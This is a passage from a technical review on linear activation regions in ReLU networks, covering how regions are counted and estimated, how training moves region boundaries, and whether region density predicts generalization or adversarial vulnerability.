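The solver fixes the switches a few at a time and abandons a combination as soon as no input can produce it. In the seven-region network, for example, it would reject 001. The solver continues until it has listed every pattern that some input can produce. The number of patterns is the exact number of activation regions in the chosen box, provided M is large enough. If M is too small, the constraints exclude regions that exist.

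Serra and colleagues counted regions this way in networks that classify handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Each network had 22 hidden units in two layers and 10 output units, and they trained ten networks for each way of dividing the hidden units between the layers. The running time depended heavily on this division. Its median was about 450,000 times as long with 19 units in the first layer and 3 in the second as with 1 in the first and 21 in the second.

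*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) saves time by estimating a lower bound. The method picks a few switches at random and requires an odd or even number of them to be on. This parity constraint removes about half of the patterns. In the seven-region network, requiring an even number of the first and third switches to be on leaves 000, 010, 101 and 111, and requiring an odd number leaves the other three.

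The algorithm adds parity constraints until no pattern is left, and repeats this many times with new random choices. If some pattern remains after r constraints in clearly more than half of the runs, the network very probably has more than 2^(r−1) activation regions. Serra and Ramalingam reported bounds that hold with a probability of at least 95%. On the same 22-unit networks, the method was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting when there were many regions, but exact counting could be faster when there were fewer than about 4,000.

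The result is only a lower bound, so the true count may be much higher. Serra and Ramalingam tightened the theoretical upper bound by using the trained weights to identify units that cannot switch, either anywhere in the box or within particular regions. The bound tightened a great deal when one layer had a single unit, but hardly at all when the layers had similar widths.

### Estimating the density near the data

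In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) measure how much region boundary lies near typical inputs instead of counting regions. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly. The boundary density at an input x is the expected amount of boundary in a very small ball around x, divided by the ball's volume. For two-dimensional inputs, this is boundary length per unit of area. Local complexity is the average of this density over the data distribution.

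They prove an approximate formula that needs only samples:

local complexity ≈ Σ E[ ‖∇z(x)‖ × φ(z(x)) × a(x) ]

The sum covers all hidden units, and the average E is over data points and bias noise. ‖∇z(x)‖, the length of the gradient of the unit's z, measures how steeply z changes with the input. φ(z) = exp(−z²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)) is the density of the noise, and it is large only if a small change in the bias would switch the unit on or off. The factor a(x) is 1 if a chain of active units connects the unit to the output, and 0 otherwise.

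For example, with σ = 0.1, the point (½, ½) in the seven-region network lies on the third unit's boundary. That unit's gradient has length √2 and φ(0) is about 3.99, so the density there is about 5.6. At (¼, ¼), the nearest boundaries are x = 0 and y = 0, each ¼ away, and the density is only about 0.35.

Each sample requires a forward pass and the gradients of the units, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of regions. But the result measures the amount of boundary between regions, not the number of regions. Boundaries whose distance from the data is large compared with the noise contribute almost nothing to it.

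The formula also implies that Patel and Montúfar's local complexity depends on the scale of the weights. If we multiply the third unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function and has the same regions. But the density at (½, ½) rises from about 5.6 to about 56, because the same noise now moves the boundary only a tenth as far. So when local complexity differs between two networks, or between two stages of training, part of the difference may come from the scale of the weights rather than the regions.

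## What does training do to the regions, and to those near the data?

In most experiments, training changes the total number of regions only by a small factor and leaves it far below the maximum for the architecture. The main exceptions are networks that fail at their task, which can lose about 95% of their regions. Training more clearly affects where the boundaries between regions lie. In several image classifiers, the boundaries first gathered around the training data and later moved away from it, toward the places where the predicted label changes.

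### Counts on whole planes and lines

The usual baseline is a 2019 set of experiments by Hanin and Rolnick. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They counted the activation regions on infinite planes, each passing through the origin and two random training images. The counts started near N²/2 for N hidden units, fell slightly, and then recovered.

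Recognizing digits may not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also gave some of the images random labels, which the network can only memorize. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units and counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count stayed near 96, one region per hidden unit, and was slightly higher for networks trained with more random labels.

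In another test, a network with the same architecture was trained for 2,000 epochs to memorize random labels for random points in the plane. It started with about 4,608 regions and gained some during training, with larger gains when there were more points to memorize. At every learning rate and initial weight scale tested, the count stayed within a small multiple of its starting value, far below the 44 million or more regions that this architecture can reach.

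Training can fail to produce enough regions even when a task requires them. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer networks with one input to reproduce functions with a known number of affine pieces. By the formula (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₃ + 1), five hidden units could be enough for 16 pieces. The smallest network that learned a 16-piece function to within 0.02 everywhere had 144 hidden units. No network with up to 192 units learned a function with 24 or 32 pieces that accurately.

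### When the task is too hard to fit

Qi and colleagues also found that the number of regions can fall sharply. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units on random points in a square, with random labels, and counted every region inside the square. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training points | At the start | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 | After 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
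| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 44 | 41 |

Qi and colleagues call the drop "expressivity saturation" and attribute it to a more complex task. But the final count rises as the number of data points grows from 200 to 500, and only then starts to fall. A likely explanation is that the network can't memorize thousands of random labels with little more than 2,200 weights and biases. Random labels carry no information about position, so a network that can't fit the individual points does best by giving nearly the same answer everywhere, and a flat function needs few regions. In their pictures, the network with 10,000 points had no effective decision boundary. Each unit that switches inside the square adds at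 least one region, so with 41 regions at most 40 of the 96 units can still switch there.

Hanin and Rolnick trained the same architecture on 5,000 random points and reported no such collapse. One reason could be that they counted regions in the whole plane. Each first-layer unit switches along a line, and the 32 first-layer lines alone divide the plane into 529 regions, wherever training moves them. A count inside a square can fall to 41 because the lines can leave the square, but a count over the whole plane can't. The two groups also used different training settings. Both groups agree that the task can become too hard, since Hanin and Rolnick's network essentially failed to learn when it had the most points to memorize.

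The size of the collapse depends on the training algorithm. With 5,000 points, the standard setup left 452 regions after 10,000 epochs, while plain stochastic gradient descent left 962, 16% below the starting count. Qi and colleagues still call this a collapse, which seems too strong a word for it. Their starting counts differ by only a few regions between runs, which is surprisingly little if the weights were drawn independently. If the runs shared their starting weights, the reported spread understates how much the results would vary with different ones.

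In a repeat of the experiment with three inputs, again using three layers of 32 units, the region count fell from 12,657 to 6,163 in 100 epochs with 100,000 random points. The drop may not last, because 100 epochs is short. With two inputs and 200 points, the count was still below its starting value after 80 epochs and later doubled.

### Training without labels

The training objective also affects the count. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* compares supervised training with self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabeled images by training a network to give similar internal representations to altered copies of the same image. Contrastive methods also push the representations of different images apart, while self-distillation methods do not.

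The study used small networks, with about 67,000 weights and biases for MNIST and 166,000 for FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. After 100 epochs of training, it counted the regions on a plane through three images from different classes. The table compares an ordinary classifier, a contrastive method (SimCLR) and a self-distillation method (SimSiam).

| Method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
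|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 12,817 | 88% | 78,178 | 80% |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 84% | 8,080 | 76% |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 79% | 10,731 | 75% |

With the same architecture, the classifier had three to ten times as many regions as the self-supervised networks. It was also more accurate, so the self-supervised networks did not match its performance with fewer regions. Its 88% accuracy is still low for MNIST, so the counts may not apply to well-trained networks. MoCo, another contrastive method, is an exception to the pattern. It produced 8,731 regions on MNIST, which is higher than the count for one of the supervised methods.

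Self-distillation can fail by giving every image almost the same representation, a failure called representation collapse. SimSiam has a component that prevents this. In an experiment without it, only about 5% of the initial regions on the plane remained after about 150 training steps. The spread of the representations, a more direct sign of collapse, did not begin its steady decline until about step 400. As with the 10,000 random points, the regions disappeared as the network's output became nearly constant.

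### Boundaries gather around the data, then leave

Most of a plane through three images is far from any realistic image, so counting regions there may miss what happens near the data. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked at small neighborhoods around data points instead. They placed 50 probes around each point, two along each of 25 random perpendicular directions, one on either side of the point and usually 0.005 away. They passed the probes through the network and counted the units that were on for some probes and off for others, because the boundaries of these units cut through the neighborhood.

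The count is approximate in deeper layers because earlier layers distort the neighborhood before it reaches them. But unlike Patel and Montúfar's local complexity, the count doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, since rescaling a unit's weights and bias doesn't change which probes turn it on.

Humayun and colleagues found three phases:

1. Soon after training starts, the number of boundaries near the data falls. This phase did not appear in networks that started with unusually large weights.
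2. The number then rises, generally until the network fits its training data.
3. Finally it falls again, often long after the network has fitted the training data.

In a network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the region count began its final fall after about 10,000 training steps. The count fell around random points as well as around training and test images, so it was unclear where the region boundaries had gone. Humayun and colleagues therefore computed the exact regions on a plane through three training images. Late in training, the boundaries were concentrated near the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the images. Humayun and colleagues call this "region migration", and it accompanied a delayed gain in robustness to small, deliberate changes in the images. If the regions around realistic images grow large enough for several test inputs to share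 one, migration would also raise a test set's redundancy ratio, the share of its inputs that add no new region.

They saw similar late falls in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small color photographs, and in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They also saw them in transformers, including a 12-layer one trained on Shakespeare. The transformers use a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, so they have no exact linear regions, and the method counts only changes in the sign of z. All of these networks are small by current standards.

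Migration came earlier in wider and deeper networks and when there was more correctly labeled training data. It came later when the network had more random labels to memorize, because the second phase lasted longer.

Batch normalization can weaken or prevent migration. It shifts and rescales the inputs to each unit, using their average and spread over a batch of training examples. Humayun and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. When they added it to a convolutional network, the first fall disappeared and the later one weakened. In a ResNet18 with batch normalization, trained on the full ImageNet photograph collection, the number of boundaries near the data kept rising, with no sign of migration. They explain that batch normalization places the boundaries as close to the training data as possible. Many image classifiers use it, so a tester shouldn't assume that a network has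 large regions around its training images.

Other training choices can have a similar effect. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, pull boundaries toward the data early in training by penalizing large values of |z|, where z is a unit's pre-activation. Within a region, the distance from an input to the line or hyperplane where the unit would switch is |z| divided by the length of the gradient of z, so reducing |z| can bring the boundary closer. The penalty weakens as training goes on. For 500 random points in a plane, it increased the number of regions. On ImageNet, it improved accuracy early in training and left the final accuracy about the same or slightly better.

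Humayun and colleagues have no theory of why migration happens so late. They observed it with Adam, a popular training algorithm, and leave other algorithms to future work.

### Within classes and between them

Özkan and Hirsch asked whether the change depends on the labels. They trained small networks to tell malignant from benign breast tumors, using a set of 569 labeled cases with 30 measurements each. They then counted the switches (points where a hidden unit turns on or off) along straight segments between cases. The table shows the average change from the start to the end of training, over 50 runs.

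| Segment between | Two layers of 64 units | Three layers of 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24.1% | −27.3% |
| Two benign cases | −22.5% | −25.9% |
| A malignant and a benign case | +18.6% | +15.5% |
| Two random points | −4.3% | −9.2% |

In the two-layer network, training reduced the average number of switches on a segment between two malignant cases from about 46 to about 35. Between a malignant and a benign case, the average rose from about 71 to about 84. Both changes occurred in all 50 runs, for both architectures. The number of switches changed little between random points that had the same scale as the data but no connection to real tumors. This suggests that training didn't simply add or remove boundaries everywhere.

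The changes were largest in the last layer. In the three-layer network, switches between malignant cases fell by 7.7% in the first layer and 48.5% in the third. Switches between the classes rose by 7.6% in the first layer and 30.5% in the third.

These results help explain why Hanin and Rolnick saw so little change. A count over a whole line or plane includes both places where boundaries become denser and places where they thin out, so the total can stay about the same while the boundaries move.

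The results also fit with region migration. A segment must cross the decision boundary if its ends belong to different classes and the network classifies both correctly, but the count doesn't show whether the new switches are near that crossing or elsewhere on the segment. Most of the change had happened by epoch 150 to 300, which is only a few hundred steps because Özkan and Hirsch updated the weights once per epoch. Migration in the MNIST network began after about 10,000 steps. The two studies may therefore have observed different processes, although step counts for such different tasks are hard to compare.

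The 50 runs combine ten ways to divide the data into training and test cases with five sets of starting weights. They show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split, but they all use data from the same 569 tumors.

### Why low-rank features go with fewer boundaries

Patel and Montúfar offer a partial theory of the late drop. In their formula for local complexity, the density of the bias noise is at most C_bias = 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the noise's standard deviation. Local complexity is therefore at most C_bias times the average total length of the units' gradients.

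Near a given input, the gradients of a layer's n units form the rows of a matrix J, which describes how a small change in the input changes every z in the layer. The rank of J is the number of independent input directions that the layer responds to. Patel and Montúfar define the layer's local rank as the average of this rank over the data. For example, if the input has 784 dimensions but the layer responds to changes in only three independent directions near every data point, its local rank is 3.

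A matrix stretches changes in some directions more than in others, and its singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The squares of the gradient lengths add up to the squares of the singular values. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. If none exceeds C_grad, the squared lengths add up to at most rank × C_grad². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lengths themselves then add up to at most C_grad × √(n × rank). Averaging over the data and adding up the layers gives

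local complexity ≤ C_bias × C_grad × Σ √(n_ℓ × LR_ℓ)

where n_ℓ is the number of units in layer ℓ and LR_ℓ is its local rank. Patel and Montúfar's published bound has the number of inputs, n₀, in place of √n_ℓ. That version can fail for a wide layer with very few inputs, such as four identical units with one input. It holds if no layer has more than n₀² units, as in their MNIST experiments, which had 784 inputs and 200 units per layer.

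A lower rank reduces the bound only if C_grad does not grow enough to offset it. For example, suppose one layer has two units with z = x and z = y, and another has two units that both have z = x. The first layer has rank 2 and the second has rank 1, but the gradient lengths add up to 2 in both. The second layer responds to fewer directions but stretches changes in x by a factor of √2 instead of 1.

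Low-rank weights lead to low-rank features, because the rank of J can't exceed the rank of any weight matrix between the input and those features. Small weights also limit the stretching. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, could therefore reduce local complexity. Patel and Montúfar combine this idea with earlier results on two stages of training. They show that the local complexity of a shallow network changes little in the first stage, when the weights stay close to their starting values. In the second stage, the network moves toward solutions with small weights, in which a few directions dominate. Their bound for this stage grows only in proportion to log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay, so stronger weight decay makes the bound smaller.

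Patel and Montúfar present the link to the two stages as a heuristic. The result they borrow assumes a smooth network, which a ReLU network is not, and their bound based on low-rank weights applies only to the best possible solution of an idealized training problem. The theory also doesn't explain why boundaries gather around the data in the middle of training.

Their experiments give this some support. In a network with four layers of 200 units, trained to map one set of random Gaussian vectors to another, local rank and local complexity both dropped sharply late in training. On other datasets, the local rank changed in more complicated ways. Networks trained with stronger weight decay typically had lower local complexity.

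Patel and Montúfar also found a late drop in local complexity in a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Their measure depends on the scale of the weights, so a change in scale alone could have caused the drop. But Humayun and colleagues saw a late drop in a very similar network using a count that does not depend on that scale, so at least some of the boundaries probably moved away from the data.

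Weight decay can't fully explain this movement. Humayun and colleagues used none outside their MNIST experiments and still saw boundaries move away from the data. When they varied its strength in a convolutional network, some amounts made the boundaries move away earlier and others later.

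## Does the density of regions near the data predict generalization?

Region density, the number of linear regions that a path meets per unit of length, does not reliably predict generalization. The generalization gap is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on fresh data from the same source. Networks with more regions near the data had larger gaps in some experiments and smaller gaps in others, and the direction of the relationship could change with the architecture. Measures of how much the output changes, or how often the predicted label changes, tracked the gap better.

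### Why density might matter, and why it might not

A network that memorizes its training data has to bend its output around individual examples, and it can bend only at region boundaries. It may therefore need more bends than a network that has learned a simple rule. Patel and Montúfar expect networks with a simple region structure to generalize better, but they leave a proof to future work. A tester with plenty of fresh labeled data can measure directly how well the network generalizes, but labels are often expensive, and counting regions doesn't require any.

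Wei and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that more regions near the data let a network draw finer decision boundaries. They designed their training penalty to create such regions.

A count also doesn't measure how much the slope changes from one region to the next. Suppose two functions of one input both change slope at ¼, ½ and ¾. The first has slopes 1, 1.01, 1 and 1.01, and the second has slopes 1, −1, 1 and −1. Both have four linear regions between 0 and 1, but the first is almost a straight line and the second is a zigzag.

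### Sensitivity tracked the gap better than density

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared two measures on thousands of fully connected image classifiers. The first, sensitivity, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the input pixels. It measures how far a little random noise in the image moves the probabilities on average. The second is a form of region density. To measure it, they shifted a test image sideways step by step to make a closed path, recorded the activation pattern at equally spaced points, and counted how many times a unit switched.

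They first compared pairs of networks that differed in only one training choice. The four choices were true or random labels, with or without data augmentation (altered copies of the images), ReLUs or units whose output levels off, and small batches or the full training set at each step. In all four cases, the option with the smaller gap also had the lower sensitivity. It also had the lower region density in three cases, but not for batch size.

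The two measures differed more when Novak and colleagues varied many choices at once. They trained 2,160 networks with different widths, depths, activation functions, optimizers and learning rates until each classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. Sensitivity was strongly related to the gap, but the number of switches generally was not. They found the same with 2,097 networks on CIFAR-100.

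They attribute the failure to network size, because a larger network has more units that can switch. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's result that the expected number of regions on a line grows at most in proportion to the number of units. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, one of the largest networks generalized best, so selecting for fewer regions would have favored other networks.

Sensitivity has its own weakness, because it depends on the network's confidence as well as its slopes. With two classes, let p be the probability of the first class and g the difference between the two raw outputs. Then

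∇p = p(1 − p) × ∇g.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A confident network can therefore have low sensitivity even where its raw outputs are steep. This helps explain why Novak and colleagues found that the network misclassified most of the images with the highest sensitivity, but also some with sensitivities many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified images. A tester who looked only for high sensitivity would miss these confident mistakes.

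Novak and colleagues studied only fully connected networks. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the comparison to convolutional networks and argues that methods for improving generalization also reduce sensitivity.

### Same density, different functions

Novak and colleagues sampled equally spaced points, so they could have missed small regions. Gamba and colleagues largely avoided this error by walking from one region boundary to the next. They measured every version of their 8-layer network, VGG8, and their narrow ResNet18 on the same 1,024 closed paths.

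They compared density to a measure that they call absolute deviation. For a segment between two inputs, let f be one of the network's raw outputs and a the straight-line interpolation between the values of f at the two ends. The absolute deviation is

∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx

along the segment, which is the area between the network's output and the straight line. A network with several outputs gives several such areas, and Gamba and colleagues combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

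For example, the segment from (−1, 1) to (5, −1) meets four of the seven-region network's regions, and the output along it starts at 1 and ends at 2. The straight line between those values is 1 + t, where t runs from 0 to 1, and the output lies below it by up to ½. The deviation is the area between the two, which is 7/24 of the segment's length, or about 1.84. Adding a fourth unit, relu(x − 3), with an output weight of 0.001 increases the number of regions the segment meets by 25%, from four to five, but increases the deviation by only about 0.2%.

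If density were a good stand-in for nonlinearity, the paths with the most regions would also have the largest deviations. Gamba and colleagues found average rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27 across all their networks and training methods, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the paths in the same order and 0 that the rankings are unrelated.

They also varied the training and checked how each measure changed on each path. In one set of experiments, they replaced some labels with noise, which forces a network to memorize. For CIFAR-10, the table shows the share of paths on which each measure was higher with the first training method than with the second.

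| Training methods compared | Deviation, both networks | Density, VGG8 | Density, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels or none | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 40% noisy labels or none | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| 60% noisy labels or none | 100% | 0% | 86% |
| 80% noisy labels or none | 99–100% | 0% | 91% |
| 100% noisy labels or none | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Without or with augmentation | 98–100% | 66% | 3% |

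Noisy labels lowered the density on almost every path in VGG8 but raised it on most paths in ResNet18, so a tester could not use the same density rule to detect memorization in both architectures. Augmentation usually improves generalization, yet it also raised ResNet18's density, on 97% of the paths. In VGG8, the effect of augmentation varied widely between training runs.

Correcting for network size can't fix this. Qi and colleagues, for example, report the number of regions per hidden unit, but each row of the table compares networks with the same architecture, so dividing by the number of units wouldn't change any percentage.

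The experiment has a flaw that could favor deviation. Gamba and colleagues stopped ordinary training on CIFAR-10 when the loss fell below 0.19, but they trained on noisy labels until the network fitted every label. Longer training can make the raw outputs larger. Doubling all the outputs doubles the deviation without changing any predicted label, so part of the difference in deviation may only reflect scale. The different training schedules may also have affected density, but density moved in opposite directions in the two architectures even though both had the same schedules.

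### More regions and lower error

Gamba and colleagues then varied the width of ResNet18 in eight steps, up to the standard size, and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. As the width grew, the test error fell, rose, and fell again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaked at a quarter of the standard width, where the network could first fit all the training labels.

Density rose with each increase in width, while the test error fell, rose, and then fell again. Absolute deviation was low in the narrowest networks, peaked at the same width as the test error, and then fell. Beyond the peak, every network fitted its training data perfectly, so its test error equaled its generalization gap. In this range, networks with more regions had smaller gaps.

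Part of the rise in density comes from the larger number of units. Gamba and colleagues attribute the fall in deviation to neighboring regions becoming more alike, which brings the function as a whole closer to a straight line even though it has more pieces. They present deviation as a check on density, not as a new way to predict generalization.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that many regions in trained networks are redundant because their affine functions are similar. It aims to reduce the number of regions for a different purpose, to help solve optimization problems that contain a trained network.

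### Counting changes of label instead

Counting decision regions instead of linear regions has had much better results. In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw a line segment between two random training images, find the network's label at 200 points along it, and count the stretches with a constant label. If the labels along a segment are cat, dog and cat again, the count is three. They average this count over 100 segments.

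Li and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The correlation between the count and the generalization gap was 0.98 within each architecture and 0.93 across all three together. They then tested nine architectures on two more datasets, and the correlations within each architecture ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet. The results also held when they counted regions in subspaces of two to five dimensions.

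The idea comes from a 2022 paper by Somepalli and colleagues, who counted decision regions on planes through three training images and called the average count the fragmentation score. They used the score to study double descent as networks became wider. Li and colleagues describe that analysis as largely qualitative and add the correlations with the generalization gap.

We can learn very little about linear regions from counts of decision regions. Gamba and colleagues' closed paths crossed roughly 78,000 linear regions on average in VGG8 and about four times as many in ResNet18. Li and colleagues' segments crossed about three decision regions in a ResNet18. The two studies used different paths and network widths, but the predicted label clearly stays the same across nearly all linear region boundaries.

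The number of linear pieces along a segment limits the number of decision regions. With two labels, the output is affine on each piece and can cross the threshold at most once there, so k pieces allow at most k + 1 decision regions. This limit is of no practical use when k is in the tens of thousands and the segment has three decision regions.

### Do the training settings drive both?

The networks in each of Li and colleagues' main comparisons differed only in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and random seed. Larger learning rates and smaller batches produced fewer decision regions, and they also tend to improve generalization. The number of regions and the generalization gap could therefore be correlated because the same settings affect both, even if neither affects the other.

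One could check this by training many networks with the same settings and seeing whether those with fewer decision regions have smaller generalization gaps. Li and colleagues trained three networks for each setting but averaged their results, which removes the variation between them.

They also followed a ResNet18 during training on CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over the settings and the correlation across them at each stage.

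| Epoch | Correlation | Generalization gap (percentage points) | Decision regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.53 | 11.2 | 3.14 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 7.3 | 3.02 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 18.2 | 3.10 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 30.4 | 3.25 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 31.6 | 3.26 |

The correlation was negative early in training and became strong only by about epoch 100. Between epochs 40 and 100, the average gap more than quadrupled, while the average count rose by less than 8%. So the count can rank finished networks, but it doesn't show how large the gap is at a given point in training. The final gap of 31.6 points is large for CIFAR-10, so the comparison must include many networks that generalize badly. A strong correlation is easier to find when generalization varies that widely.

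Data augmentation can also change the relation. When Li and colleagues added randomly cropped and flipped images, the correlation remained high, but networks with a given count had a smaller gap than those trained without augmentation. A tester would therefore need to know how a network was trained before using its count to estimate its gap.

Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the effect of the learning rate. They consider a network with one hidden layer, no biases and fixed output weights, trained by gradient descent. Their argument has three steps:

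1. On a segment between two training points, the number of decision regions is at most two more than the number of units that are on at one end plus the number on at the other.
2. If many units are on at the training points, the loss must curve sharply as the weights change.
3. In practice, gradient descent tends to settle where this curvature is about 2 divided by the learning rate. They take this as an assumption.

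A larger learning rate therefore means less curvature, fewer active units and a smaller upper limit on the number of decision regions. The limit also grows with the number of training examples, so it can be very loose for a large dataset.

The same argument limits the number of linear regions. In this kind of network, each unit switches at most once along a segment and, if it switches, is on at exactly one end. The number of activation regions on the segment is therefore at most one more than the total in the first step. The theory gives essentially the same limit for both counts, so it can't explain why decision regions predict the gap so much better.

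### Attempts to change the regions

To find out whether density affects generalization, researchers would have to change density and keep everything else the same. Wei and colleagues' penalty comes closest to this. On random points in a plane, it increased the number of regions in two small architectures, each with and without batch normalization. Test accuracy was also higher during most of training in all four cases, which is the opposite of what the simplicity hypothesis predicts.

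This is still weak evidence that more regions help, because smaller pre-activations can also speed up training directly, and the task loss did fall faster with the penalty. Wei and colleagues also did not count regions on ImageNet.

*Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities differ between neighboring activation regions that contain training inputs. The five networks in the experiment were trained on random labels and had depths from 2 to 6 and a width of 256. The average divergence fell from 4.23 in the shallowest network to 0.002 in the deepest, and the generalization gap fell from 0.547 to 0.333.

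The paper treats this as support for a theorem that the average divergence is an upper limit on the generalization error. But in the three deepest networks the gap is larger than the divergence, and at depth 6 it is more than 160 times as large. The numbers therefore don't fit the limit as the paper describes it, unless that limit includes a large constant. The gap is also hard to interpret because the labels are random. No network can predict random labels better than chance on fresh data, so a smaller gap only means the network memorized less. A network that gives nearly the same answer everywhere would have a small gap and a small divergence without having learned anything.

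### A bound based on occupied regions

There is now a theorem that connects activation regions to generalization, though it uses the number of regions that contain training inputs instead of region density. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, study networks that predict a number from an input. They keep the n training inputs fixed and assume that the measured values contain random noise. They then ask how much worse the network would do on new measurements at the same inputs. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², they prove that

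expected gap ≤ √(8RDσ²/n) + 2Dσ²/n

where R is the expected training loss and D is the expected effective dimension. The effective dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the fitted network can follow the noise.

For networks with one hidden layer, they show that

effective dimension ≤ κ × (M + S).

M is the number of activation regions that contain at least one training input. S measures how much the network's response to changes in its weights varies within those regions, and κ depends on the curvature of the training objective. Regions matter because, inside each one, the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are a linear function of the input. Nearby inputs in the same region therefore have similar derivatives, so a few examples can represent many.

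The bound on the gap is useful only if many training inputs share regions, so that the training set's redundancy ratio, (n − M)/n, is close to 1. If each input has its own region, M equals n and, with κ = 1, the last term of the bound is at least 2σ² however much data there is. S must also be small, so having few regions is not enough on its own.

Kharel and colleagues tested this with 2,048 artificial inputs and found that M was orders of magnitude smaller than the network's 51,712 parameters. M can't exceed the number of inputs, so 2,048 is a better comparison than the parameter count. They have no general theory of how small M will be, so they measure it. The theorem also requires the fitted predictions to change in a regular way as the noise changes, and it doesn't cover new inputs, which are what testers usually care about.

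### What density leaves out

Along a path, the total change in slope is the number of places where the slope changes times the average size of the change. Region density gives only the first factor. Novak and colleagues considered measuring the total but counted switches instead, partly because the total takes much more computation. Counting switches works as a substitute if the average size is similar in the networks being compared. It can fail when the average size differs, as in Gamba and colleagues' experiment with wider networks. Past the peak in test error, the number of regions kept growing while the deviation fell, so the slope changes must have become smaller or canceled one another.

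Density could still improve predictions of generalization when combined with the other measures. Researchers could test this by checking whether, among networks with similar sensitivity, deviation and decision-region counts, those with fewer linear regions have smaller generalization gaps. Novak and colleagues and Gamba and colleagues compared density to their preferred measures separately, and Li and colleagues did not count linear regions. Until someone runs such a test, a tester has little reason to treat a low region density as a sign that a network will generalize well, or a high one as a sign that it has memorized its training data.

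## Do regions explain where a network behaves unexpectedly?

The number of linear regions near an input does not reliably predict whether a network will behave unexpectedly there. A tiny change to an input can flip the predicted label without crossing a region boundary, and a network can give a wrong answer with very high confidence inside one huge region far from its training data. Several networks became more resistant to adversarial inputs late in training, as boundaries moved away from the data, but nobody has shown that the movement caused this. Activation patterns are more useful for recognizing inputs that are unlike the training data.

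### Small changes that flip the label

When an input crosses one unit's boundary, the gradient of the network's output changes by c × ∇z, where z is the unit's pre-activation and c is the rate at which the network's output changes with the unit's output. At a distance d beyond the boundary, the output differs from what the previous region's formula would give by |c| × ‖∇z‖ × d, so a single crossing makes little difference at first.

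For example, moving from (0.45, 0.45) to (0.55, 0.55) in the seven-region network crosses the line x + y = 1. The formula for the starting region, x + y, would give 1.1 at the end point, but the network outputs 1. If outputs above ½ are labeled "yes", the label is "yes" at both points. Moving from (0.24, 0.24) to (0.26, 0.26) crosses no boundary, but the output rises from 0.48 to 0.52 and the label changes from "no" to "yes".

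An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a network mislabel it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows that even a purely linear model, which has only one region, can have them if it has enough inputs. Suppose a model takes 784 pixels as input, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Shifting every pixel by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by 784 × 0.05 × 0.03, or about 1.18. Shifting each pixel by 0.03 in a random direction typically changes the output by only about 0.04, because most of the effects cancel. The same arithmetic applies inside any region of a ReLU network. When one pixel of Gopinath and colleagues' digit turned black, the network's label changed from 3 to 8, but the activation pattern stayed the same throughout.

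Other adversarial changes do cross boundaries. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed the exact regions along lines starting at test images. Lines in the adversarial direction crossed more regions than lines in a random direction. They conclude that the networks they tested were less linear around an image than the linear explanation assumes. They also found much less nonlinearity in networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks provably robust, and suggest that this may contribute to the robustness. But the slope may have changed very little at the extra crossings, in which case they had little to do with the change of label.

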